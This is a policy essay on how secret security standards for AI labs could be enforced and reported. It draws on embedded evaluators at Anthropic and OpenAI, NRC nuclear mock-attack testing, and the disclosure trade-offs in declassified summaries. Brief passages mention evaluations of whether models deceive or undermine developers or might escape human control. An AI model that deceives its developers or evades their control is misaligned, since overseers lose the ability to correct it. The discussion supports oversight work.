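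The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to investigate major computer break-ins, and its members were senior officials and private security experts. In 2024 it found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese group from breaking into senior American officials' email accounts through its systems, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. No other American body had come so close to doing what a panel on AI labs would have to do, which is to examine a powerful company's defences against foreign spies and tell the public plainly if they were not good enough.

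The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, on 20 January 2025. At the time, the board was investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone companies. No statute had created the board, so the department did not need Congress's permission to stop its work.

A law would have helped the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the privacy board had one and still lost its quorum. That law set fixed terms but did not require the president to have a reason for removing a member. It is uncertain whether the courts would now uphold such a requirement, for this board or for inspectors general. Congress may do better to place a panel outside the executive branch. An agency cannot dismiss the members of an Academies committee, although it can delay their access to secrets or decline to pay for another study.

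### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to admit outside experts through private agreements. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The argument for cleared panels is similar. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and rule out people who hold shares in the company they evaluate.

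On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of their agreements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and the researchers involved | A handful of models, selected tests and past records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
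| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in preset categories, and decides what falls into each | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports; Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees tell it | One report; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

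The details about METR come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The details about Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

METR will also work at OpenAI, to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work. He welcomed the four agreements but argued they fell short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce also stated in *Announcing an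 Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce's terms include some useful protections. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and it will publish which access requests the company refused. Its complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will read what the public cannot. However, OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends.

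### What the first results from Anthropic show

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

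Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, say that it had relied on redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment, not just information in the preset categories from its October announcement.

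METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic. On the same day, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier risk report that May. It published both its original review and a version updated for revisions it expected Anthropic to make, and explained the differences. Readers could therefore see how the review had changed, which GAO's readers could not do with the NRC's drafts until auditors compared them.

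Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners usually work for a government regulator, which has a legal right to enter a bank and can order it to correct its faults. METR, Apollo and the others have only the rights and duties that their agreements give them, and a company can decline to renew an agreement. No secret government standard exists for them to apply, and if the government wrote one, a company could not show it to them until officials had cleared them to read it.

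The announced work at OpenAI concerns whether models might deceive or undermine their developers, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic was about the speed of research. Neither tests whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. An evaluator with a company laptop and access to internal tools might notice poor security, but would need permission to attack the network and different skills to test it properly.

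In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can audit AI safety yet. She points out that companies rarely make structured claims that an evaluator could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She thinks the evidence should be public so that many people can work out what the standards should be.

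Her objection is less serious for security than for the behaviour of models, because cleared evaluators would have a better standard to judge against. People have been testing computer networks by attacking them for decades, and RAND's five levels already describe which attackers a lab should withstand. Her remedy is also less suitable for security. Detailed evidence about a lab's weaknesses would help thieves, so evaluators would have a better reason to keep it private.

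In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that a developer make specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. This method would also work well for cleared panels. For example, a lab might claim that no single employee could copy its model weights, and cleared evaluators could try to do it with one employee's permissions. They could then publish the result without describing the test.

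Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Evaluators of security would benefit most from clearances and a legal right of entry, which no company can give them.

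## How can anyone tell whether a secret standard is enforced?

Outside evaluators can work inside an AI company only while the company agrees, but the NRC can test a nuclear power plant without an invitation. Federal law requires it to stage a mock attack at each plant at least once every three years and to report the results to Congress, including a version the public can read. Citizens can therefore learn more about enforcement at reactors than at airport checkpoints, where the only failure rates they have seen were leaked. But these mock attacks have a long history of misleading results.

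### From the security plan to the yearly report

Before a plant can operate, the NRC must approve its security plan, in which the operator explains how it will defeat the attackers described in the design basis threat (DBT). Inspectors then visit to check that the plant follows the plan. They look at areas such as guard training, alarms, staff vetting and computer security.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how force-on-force tests, or mock attacks, worked in 2025. Inspectors walked around the site and tested possible attacks on a model of it. They wrote scenarios aimed at the site's weak points, with advice from serving special operations troops. Mock attackers then tried to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the fuel pool, and a team of guards tried to stop them, using simulated weapons. Other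 guards stayed on normal duty in case of a real attack.

Inspectors grade most problems at power plants by colour, from green (very low significance) to red (high significance). Once a plant has corrected a green problem, the NRC takes no further action. For worse problems it can inspect again, fine the operator or order the plant to shut down. Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to report each year to one committee in each chamber of Congress, in classified and unclassified form, on every test and any corrections that followed.

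In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections, 17 of them at power plants, and planned two exercises in each. It cancelled three exercises because of bad weather and a lapse in government funding, which left 33. It rated the guards' performance effective in 30, ineffective in two and marginal in one. In the marginal exercise, the guards prevented a disaster, but only after the attackers had reached some of the equipment they needed to destroy.

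The public version does not name the sites that failed or explain what went wrong. Both ineffective exercises led only to green findings, which mean a problem of "very low" significance, so a plant can fail its mock attack and have nothing worse on its public record.

The other inspection results are also hard to interpret. Inspectors made 64 findings in 2025, 48 per cent fewer than in 2024, although the number of inspections fell by only a tenth. The NRC attributed much of the drop to fewer problems with computer security, access control and equipment, but also to changes in how it inspects. In June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant was performing badly. Readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from improvements at the plants rather than from inspectors checking less.

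### Sleeping guards and rubber guns

Earlier public ratings hid some obvious failures. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) found that inspectors issued 72 "non-cited" security violations and no cited ones in 2000 and 2001. A plant did not have to reply in writing to a non-cited violation, and inspectors did not routinely check that it had fixed the problem.

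At one plant, an inspector found a guard who had slept on duty for more than half an hour. The NRC treated this as a non-cited violation because nobody had attacked the plant during that time, and because inspectors had not caught its guards sleeping more than twice in the past year. At another plant, guards let several people in without searching them, although detectors had found metal in their clothing. The NRC rated both plants as meeting its security objectives.

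GAO also read the reports on all 80 force-on-force evaluations that the NRC had run between 1991 and September 2001. The NRC tested each plant about once every eight years and gave up to 12 months' notice. The mock attackers were often off-duty guards or managers, who had no training in terrorist tactics and sometimes had an interest in seeing the plant win. Some participants carried rubber guns, which made it hard to tell who had shot whom.

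Many plants used the notice to train their guards specially, bring in extra guards or add barriers, and they could drop these improvements afterwards.

| Defences on the day | Evaluations | Evaluations in which attackers won at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the security plan required, or with specially trained guards | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As the security plan required | 35 | 19 (54%) |

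The gap is large, though the plants that prepared may have differed in other ways. Normal defences may also have failed more than 54 per cent of the time. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the plans required, though the written reports mentioned them in only 11 cases. If the official was right, at least seven of the 35 supposedly normal evaluations also had extra guards.

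The NRC replied that the problems were relatively minor and that GAO had overlooked changes made since September 2001. GAO answered that most of those changes had strengthened the plants, not the NRC's checks on them. The NRC had suspended both its annual inspections and its mock attacks after September 2001. GAO thought the NRC could learn from the Energy Department, which trained a dedicated team of attackers and required its sites to keep any improvements they made for a test.

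A year later the NRC was preparing to resume regular testing against its tougher DBT. In *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, GAO testimony to Congress, Wells (2004) warned that the agency was approving the plants' new security plans largely on paper, generally without visiting the sites. Many of the plans followed a template and left out where guards would be stationed or how long they would take to reach their positions. The NRC would have to rely on mock attacks to find out whether the plans worked, and it would need three years to test every site.

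Wells also questioned who would play the attackers. The NRC was considering a team from a company that the nuclear industry had selected and that already supplied the guards at about half the sites. Its mock attackers would often have tested their own colleagues, and beating them convincingly could have embarrassed their employer in front of its customers. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest in the tests, but let the agency decide which precautions were necessary.

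By 2006 the tests were more frequent and more realistic, with laser equipment in place of rubber guns. *Nuclear Power* (2006) describes three inspections that GAO auditors watched at two sites. At one site, attackers got into the protected area in all three scenarios and reached their targets in two. Nobody could be sure the attackers had won, because the guards might have "killed" them first. The referees who should have settled this were plant employees who had volunteered and had no security background.

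The programme worked as it should here. After an exercise exposed a possible weakness, the NRC ordered a second inspection. The operator said it spent $37 million on improvements, and the NRC tested the site again and concluded that its defence was adequate.

The auditors also found two problems with the exercises. Before one mock attack, a lapse in protecting the scenario may have let guards learn the plan in advance, much as guards at the Y-12 weapons site received answers to a security test in 2012. The exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so if they stopped it at the outer fence, the NRC learned nothing about how they would defend the reactor building.

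### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The nuclear industry has long wanted to run its own security tests. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, recounts that mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, and that the NRC then cancelled the programme. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, formally objected, and the NRC reinstated them after staff took their concerns to the press. The industry then proposed running the exercises itself while the NRC observed. The agency was close to agreeing when the attacks of September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular.

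Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has campaigned for stricter nuclear security. He overstates how independent the old tests were. He writes that the NRC provided the attackers, but GAO found that plants had used their own staff or guards from other operators.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its security rules to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The agency's staff responded in February 2026 with *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, which proposed cutting security inspections from about 287 hours per plant each year to between 149 and 170. Time spent on force-on-force tests would fall from 131 hours a year to between 48 and 69.

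In April, the NRC's commissioners approved most of these proposals in *Staff Requirements* (2026), but went further on who should run the tests. The NRC set its new force-on-force procedure to start on 1 July 2026.

| | Until the end of 2025 | 2026 to 2028 | From 2029, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises in each three-year cycle | Two, run by the NRC | One run by the NRC and one run by the plant under NRC inspection | One, run by the plant while the NRC observes |
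| Who writes the scenarios for NRC-run exercises | The NRC | The plant, if it wants to, subject to NRC approval | No NRC-run exercises |
| Overall verdict | Effective, marginal, indeterminate or ineffective | None under the new approach | None expected |

Some of this began before Trump's order. In May 2024, the commissioners approved cutting the NRC-run exercises from two to one. The staff wanted to restore the second exercise in 2026, arguing that a single one might end quickly or test only one line of attack, but the commissioners refused.

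Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argued that operators know their plants better than the NRC does, so their involvement will make the scenarios more realistic. He also said that verdicts had encouraged both sides to focus on winning instead of learning. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) adds that the agency will still review and approve the scenarios.

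These are reasonable arguments about how to improve a plant's defences. An operator that does not fear a bad verdict may agree to a harder test, and interruptions for safety can distort the result of a mock gunfight. But the public loses the number it could most easily understand, the count of failed exercises. The NRC staff acknowledged that the yearly report would need a new format because inspectors would no longer reach a formal verdict on each exercise. The 2025 figures may therefore be the last to include that count for a full year.

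The NRC's commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declined significantly. A decline will be harder to detect with fewer inspection hours and no verdicts to compare from year to year. The staff themselves listed six drawbacks, including that the NRC might be slower to find computer security problems and that the quality of the scenarios plants write might vary. People might also think that oversight had become less direct and plants less accountable for fixing problems.

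Lyman calls the move to plant-run tests "legally dubious" and points out that the staff had not offered the commissioners this option. Under Section 170D, "the Commission shall conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises. The NRC would have to argue that watching a plant's own exercise counts as conducting an evaluation. It has discretion under the law over how to handle conflicts of interest, but that does not obviously settle who must conduct the evaluation.

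The exercises may also become easier. The NRC staff planned to evaluate an industry-developed scoring method, modelled on the Energy Department's, that would limit how many of the attackers' abilities in the DBT a single scenario could include. They would also stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through narrow unguarded openings, and would rely on other inspections to find weaknesses to those tactics. A plant could then pass its exercises without facing some of the tactics it must be able to defeat.

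Plants may also practise less. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would cut the number of tactical drills that plants must run each year from four to two. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year, although the plant would still hold at least one annually. The NRC argued that plants have mature training programmes that do not depend on each guard taking part every year. Public comments closed on 27 July, and the NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

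The proposed rule would also let plants choose a different definition of failure. They must now prevent significant damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. The alternative would require them to prevent a release of radiation above a set dose. Lyman argues that terrorists could then cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as sabotage. The NRC expects existing reactors to meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage. But if the definition changes, later results will not be comparable with earlier ones.

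### What a run of clean tests proves

Even a fair and realistic test says little if nobody repeats it. Suppose the attackers have the same chance, *p*, of winning each test. The chance that the defenders win *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find out how bad the defences could be despite a perfect record, set this equal to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For a perfect record, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the highest true rate at which that record would have had at least a 5 per cent chance of happening.

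| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |

If a government tested five AI labs once each, and all five passed, the result would still be compatible with attackers succeeding 45 per cent of the time. The labs might be much more secure than that, but five tests would be too few to show it.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help to predict the result of another. If the same testers try the same method 20 times, they may learn little more than they did from the first attempt. The NRC's exercises have this problem because it usually ran two at each site, against the same barriers and a similar group of guards. If all 33 exercises had been independent, a similar calculation based on their two failures would give an upper bound of about 18 per cent, but the real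 uncertainty is larger.

Combining results from several sites also assumes that the sites are similar. If the five labs differ, 45 per cent is still a valid upper bound on their average failure rate, but it could be far too low for the weakest lab. A lab whose defences fail four times out of five would pass a single test one time in five. One clean test gives an upper bound of only 95 per cent on a particular lab's failure rate.

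The tests must also measure a plant's usual defences. When plants strengthened their defences before a mock attack, the results showed how well those temporary defences worked, and more tests of the same kind would not have corrected the error. Because mock attackers stay within the design basis threat (DBT), passing any number of tests cannot show that the standard itself is adequate.

### How a government could test an AI lab

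An AI lab's main worry is that someone will copy its model weights, so a test would imitate that theft. Instead of the real weights, testers could try to copy a dummy file of the same size, filled with worthless numbers, that the lab protects in exactly the same way.

| Test | What the testers would attempt | What would make the result misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced intrusion | To get into the lab's network from outside | Security staff know the date and are watching more closely than usual |
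| Theft of dummy weights | To copy the dummy file and get it out of the lab | The lab guards the dummy better than the real weights |
| Insider exercise | To reach the dummy file with an ordinary employee's access | The lab picks an employee with unusually little access |

A few people at the lab would have to know about each test so they could stop it if it threatened real systems and prevent staff from calling the police. Their role would be similar to that of the referees in a force-on-force test. The government should train them and forbid them to warn the security team.

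The testers need a legal right to attack a lab's systems. Breaking into a company's computers without permission is normally a crime, and a lab that can refuse permission can also insist on a time that suits it. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI and national security allows for joint mock attacks, but only with willing companies. Congress could make testing compulsory, or agencies could require it in their contracts with labs, though a contract might cover only the systems the government buys.

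The NSA probably knows best how foreign spies would attack, but if it also wrote the baseline, it would have some reason to prefer results that made its standard look successful. A separate agency could choose the targets and judge the results while the NSA supplied some of the testers. Private security firms could do part of the work if they did not also sell their services to the labs. Firms that did would have the same conflict of interest as the guard company whose staff might have attacked its own customers' plants.

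Even skilled testers could not fully imitate a government willing to spend years on one target, so they could more realistically test a lab against RAND's Security Level 3, which covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, than against Level 5. Repeated testing would also be slow. Sixty tests spread over five labs would mean 12 at each, which would take three years at one per quarter. By then a lab might have rebuilt much of its network, making the early results out of date.

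The agency could still publish useful totals each year:

- the number of tests it planned, completed and cancelled
- how often the testers got the dummy file out
- how often the lab noticed them before they finished
- how many weaknesses the labs had corrected by the deadline
- how many labs passed a retest.

The number of intrusions that the labs noticed would be especially useful, because a real theft of weights is easy to miss. The agency should also report cancelled tests separately, so that a lab could not improve its apparent success rate by postponing difficult ones.

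These results would be easier to judge than those of a mock gunfight. Referees at a nuclear plant may disagree about whether a guard shot an attacker in time, but investigators could usually establish whether the dummy file had left the lab. If the agency defined failure in advance and kept the same definition from year to year, the public could at least see whether the testers were succeeding more or less often.

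## How much can be published without helping an attacker?

Officials may object that publishing yearly test results, or any other figures about a lab's defences, would help an attacker, and they are sometimes right. Security specialists have disagreed since the 19th century about how much a defender should hide.

### When secrecy makes a system safer

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Most cryptographers accept this principle. An enemy will probably learn the design sooner or later, and it is much easier to replace a key than a whole system. Publishing the design also lets outside experts find mistakes in it.

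Soldiers tend to take the opposite view, and nobody expects a military base to publish a map of its booby traps. The American law professor Swire (2001) tried to explain how both groups could be right in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. He used the example of a pit hidden under leaves. It may catch the first intruder, but anyone who survives the fall or sees it happen can tell others where the pit is. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack, though the defender can restore the surprise by digging new pits in different places. A hidden camera stays useful for longer because intruders can walk past it without learning that it exists.

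Attackers can probe many computer systems repeatedly with little effort, so Swire thought secrecy generally protects them less well than it protects a military base. In 2004 he developed this idea into a model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. The model is based on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
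|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell defenders, if possible without telling attackers |

Different parts of a security baseline for AI labs would belong in different cells. The number of armed intruders that a data centre's guards must be able to defeat is military information, because attackers would benefit from knowing it and officials can tell the labs privately. A newly discovered flaw in widely used software falls under information sharing. A design for hardware that stops anyone copying model weights might benefit from open criticism.

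According to the same summary, disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them and the information can't be sent to them alone. The government can easily reach a handful of AI labs, so this test alone would justify publishing very little. But citizens also need information to judge whether officials are doing their jobs. Swire argued that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, because they face no competitors. So it would be unwise to let the agency that wrote a baseline decide alone what to release about it.

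Swire's critics doubted that anyone could apply the model reliably. The computer security blog Shostack + Friends pointed out that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that defenders who underestimate it make bad decisions. Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, objected that people notice a stolen chair but may not notice a hacked computer. An AI lab has the same problem, because it may not know how often spies have explored its network and therefore which of its secrets they have already learned.

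### The case for hiding the threat level

Officials have a good reason to hide the details of a design basis threat (DBT), because attackers who knew its limits could plan to exceed them. If a published baseline for AI labs did not cover dishonest employees, for example, spies would know to try bribery.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not settle how much of a threat level can be published, because a threat level is partly like a key and partly like a design. Like a key, it is less useful once an attacker knows it. But officials cannot change it overnight, because plants would need time to hire guards and build barriers, and many people at many sites have to know it. According to NEI Magazine, it was well known that the American nuclear standard of the 1990s assumed three attackers, helped by one insider who supplied information but did not fight. The standard had barely changed since the 1970s,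 so outsiders had a long time to learn it.

Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Swire noted that attackers can see a high wall from far away and may decide not to try. Publishing a demanding threat level might discourage attackers in the same way, but publishing a weak one would encourage them. Secrecy is therefore most useful when a standard is weak, which is also when the public most needs to know about it.

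Some details could also expose intelligence sources. Suppose a baseline required labs to check a particular computer part for tampering because an informant had described how a foreign spy agency tampers with it. If the government published that requirement, the agency could change its method and start looking for the informant. Waiting a year before publishing might not help, because the informant could still be in place.

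Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive secrecy, nevertheless argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that transparency cannot protect labs from Chinese espionage. Arnold proposed that the government treat the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. This is a strong argument for keeping the models and methods secret, but a weaker one for hiding how well the labs protect them. Like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, model weights have to stay secret even if the rules for protecting them do not. Arnold also wants the government to audit the labs' data centres. The government could publish how many failed without revealing anything about the models inside.

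### The nuclear threat standard in two layers

American nuclear regulators divide their threat standard into a public regulation and protected guidance. The regulation, *Purpose and scope* (section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), describes well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed" and can strike as one group or as several groups from different directions. They may have inside help, and they carry "suitable weapons, including hand-held automatic weapons".

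A reader can infer that plants must prepare for more than a lone gunman. If a group has at least two people, several groups would mean at least four attackers, more than the three of the 1990s. But the text would fit 40 attackers equally well. The word "including" means the list of weapons is incomplete, so a reader cannot tell whether the attackers have rocket-propelled grenades.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced the current regulation, explains that the missing details are in "adversary characteristics documents", which only people with the right clearance and a need-to-know may read. The NRC also removed the phrases "several persons" and "small group" from the regulation because it considered them too subjective. Those phrases had at least suggested a small force, but the new wording about groups sets no upper limit.

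However, the NRC explained how it chose the number. Its staff analysed the size of the groups behind hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones. They also studied terrorists' training manuals and attacks on guarded sites. Some members of the public thought plants should prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in September 2001. The NRC replied that one official report had counted those hijackings as four separate attacks, and another as a single act by four teams. Outsiders could therefore criticise the method without knowing the number. For example, they could ask whether past attacks on ordinary targets are a good guide to what terrorists would bring to a nuclear plant.

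Some commenters accused the NRC of making rules in secret, because it could change the numbers in its protected documents without telling anyone. The NRC answered that these documents were only guidance and that the regulation contained every legal requirement. That may be legally correct, but a plant that ignored the guidance would risk being defeated in its mock attacks. The NRC can also revise the guidance without a new public rulemaking as long as the changes fit the regulation, which is worded broadly enough to allow for either four attackers or 40.

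Companies' complaints about cost can also affect the layer of the standard that the public cannot read. The NRC accepted that it may not legally consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, but said that it may consider the relative costs of different ways to comply when it settles details in the protected guidance. It had also shown drafts of the protected documents to the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, while the public was still commenting on the regulation. The NRC said that the institute needed the drafts to help plants plan their defences, and that it had accepted no private comments on the rule.

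A government could reduce these problems by announcing every change to the protected layer, with its date and whether it made the standard stricter or weaker. If officials lowered the number of attackers that plants must prepare for, the announcement would let citizens ask why without revealing the old number or the new one. If officials thought that even this would encourage terrorists, they could delay the announcement until plants had adjusted.

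The NRC's June 2026 proposal shows why such announcements would matter. It would delete a rule that each plant must have at least ten armed responders. That number has been public, even though an attacker could read it too. Publishing a minimum is safer than publishing an exact figure, because a plant may have more responders than the rule requires. The proposal would also let plants rely entirely on the police or other outside forces if the NRC's commissioners approved.

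In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) criticized the plan on the day it appeared, arguing that local police have other duties and might arrive late. UCS could argue this because the requirement for guards was public. If the NRC had instead quietly reduced the number of attackers in its guidance, UCS might never have known.

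### Publishing who is covered

Export controls offer another way to divide a rule into public and secret parts. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points out that the US government has long published technical limits for goods with military uses, such as the key length of encryption products or the performance of computer hardware. Companies can work out whether the rules apply to them, while the government's methods for assessing the goods stay classified. De Mooy wants a similar public threshold for the government's reviews of new AI models.

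These thresholds are fairly safe to publish because they define which companies must comply without revealing how to beat the defences. The main danger is that companies will stay just below them to avoid the rules. After the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed versions for Chinese customers that fell just below the limits. De Mooy acknowledges that developers can likewise stay just under a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, or improve a model cheaply after its main training. She would use such a threshold only as a first screen and let officials update it.

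A security baseline could have a public threshold of this kind too. The government could announce, for example, that the baseline applies to any company whose models exceed a certain level of ability, and to every data centre that stores their weights. Employees, investors and neighbouring companies would then know whether a particular lab had to comply. Foreign spies would learn little, because they already know which labs are worth stealing from.

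### How a summary can mislead

Most citizens will learn about the protected parts of a baseline only from declassified summaries. The agency that holds the secrets may write a summary, or an overseer may write one that the agency then checks. Either way, the agency helps choose what the public reads, and it may have an interest in the result.

The best-known American failure concerned Iraq's weapons programmes. In October 2002, five months before the US-led invasion, American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of them, and the CIA released a public version. A Senate committee compared the two in 2004 and found that the public version omitted important dissents and overstated what the agencies knew about Iraq's alleged stockpiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

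Some of the edits were very small. According to a news report reposted by the Global Policy Forum, the classified text read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical weapons. The public version dropped "We assess that", which presented the judgement as a fact. It also left out the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile. According to the committee's conclusions, which Progress Pond reproduced, the public version did not name the agencies that disagreed, although they were widely regarded as the leading experts on the disputed points. It omitted one dissent, about Iraqi drones, altogether.

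Readers could not discover these changes from the public version alone. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, the White House approved the release of another version in July 2003, after the invasion. The CIA released a third in June 2004, in response to a request from the group.

Overseers can make this kind of editing harder by agreeing on the rules before anyone knows the results. A fixed template would list the questions every summary must answer, so that officials could not drop a question because the answer was embarrassing. The template should also require the summary to express the same doubts as the classified version. The overseers should sign the summary, because their reputations would suffer if it misrepresented what they found. Any overseer who disagrees should be allowed to publish a dissent after the usual check for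 secrets.

A deadline would prevent an agency from delaying bad news. The public waited almost seven months for GAO's summary of its 2007 report on nuclear materials, and the NRC criticised the National Academies' study of spent fuel three weeks before the public could read it. A public summary should also state how many findings it leaves out. Readers would then know that it was incomplete, and a sudden rise in the number of omitted findings would give Congress a reason to ask questions.

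The Shostack + Friends Blog (2013) suggested another safeguard for organisations that publish details of attacks on their own systems. They would keep a randomly chosen share of attacks secret, perhaps 20 to 50 per cent, and disclose each of the others at a random time after repairing the damage. Attackers could not be sure why an attack had not been disclosed, and readers would have less reason to suspect that the organisation had hidden the most embarrassing cases. This could work for past incidents at AI labs, but not for weaknesses that remain open, because officials have to withhold all of those.

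### Two summaries of the same review

Suppose that a panel with full clearances has reviewed how six AI labs comply with a classified baseline. The review and both of the summaries below are fictional. In the first, the agency that wrote the baseline describes the panel's findings:

> An expert panel examined security at the leading AI laboratories. The laboratories have corrected most of the weaknesses that inspectors found. During the year, they defeated 17 attempts by skilled testers to steal a protected file. Further details must remain classified.

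Every sentence in the summary is true, but it omits the five successful attempts out of the 22 that the testers completed. It also leaves out whether the labs had to comply and whether the baseline was strong enough.

In the second summary, the panel answers questions from a template that it agreed with the agency before the review began:

1. The baseline binds six laboratories. Officials last revised it in March.
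2. We read the whole baseline, the threat assessment behind it and every laboratory's inspection records. The agency refused 3 of our 40 requests for further documents.
3. In March, officials tightened nine requirements and relaxed two after laboratories objected to the cost. New intelligence supported only one of the two relaxations.
4. A laboratory that met the baseline would probably stop criminal groups and a single dishonest employee. We are not confident that it would stop a leading foreign intelligence service. One of our seven members disagrees and has attached a statement.
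5. Testers completed 22 of 24 planned attempts to steal a dummy file. Five succeeded, and the laboratories noticed two of those five.
6. The laboratories corrected 27 of 31 weaknesses by the deadline.
7. We have withheld three findings and sent them to the congressional intelligence committees.
8. The agency removed two details from our draft but changed none of our conclusions. All seven of us have signed this summary.

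| Line | What the public learns | Why it is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The baseline is compulsory and recent | Neither fact describes a defence |
| 2 | The panel saw most of the evidence, but not all | The refused documents remain unidentified |
| 3 | Cost influenced one change that the evidence did not support | An attacker cannot tell which requirement changed |
| 4 | The experts doubt that the baseline is adequate against the strongest attackers | It gives broad types of attacker, without methods or weak points |
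| 5 | Testers got in nearly a quarter of the time, and labs missed most of the thefts | It does not identify the labs or the methods that worked |
| 6 | Labs correct most faults, but not all of them on time | An attacker cannot tell where the other four are |
| 7 | The summary is incomplete, and Congress has the rest | The number does not reveal the subjects |
| 8 | The experts stand by the summary, and the agency did not alter their verdict | It contains nothing about the labs' defences |

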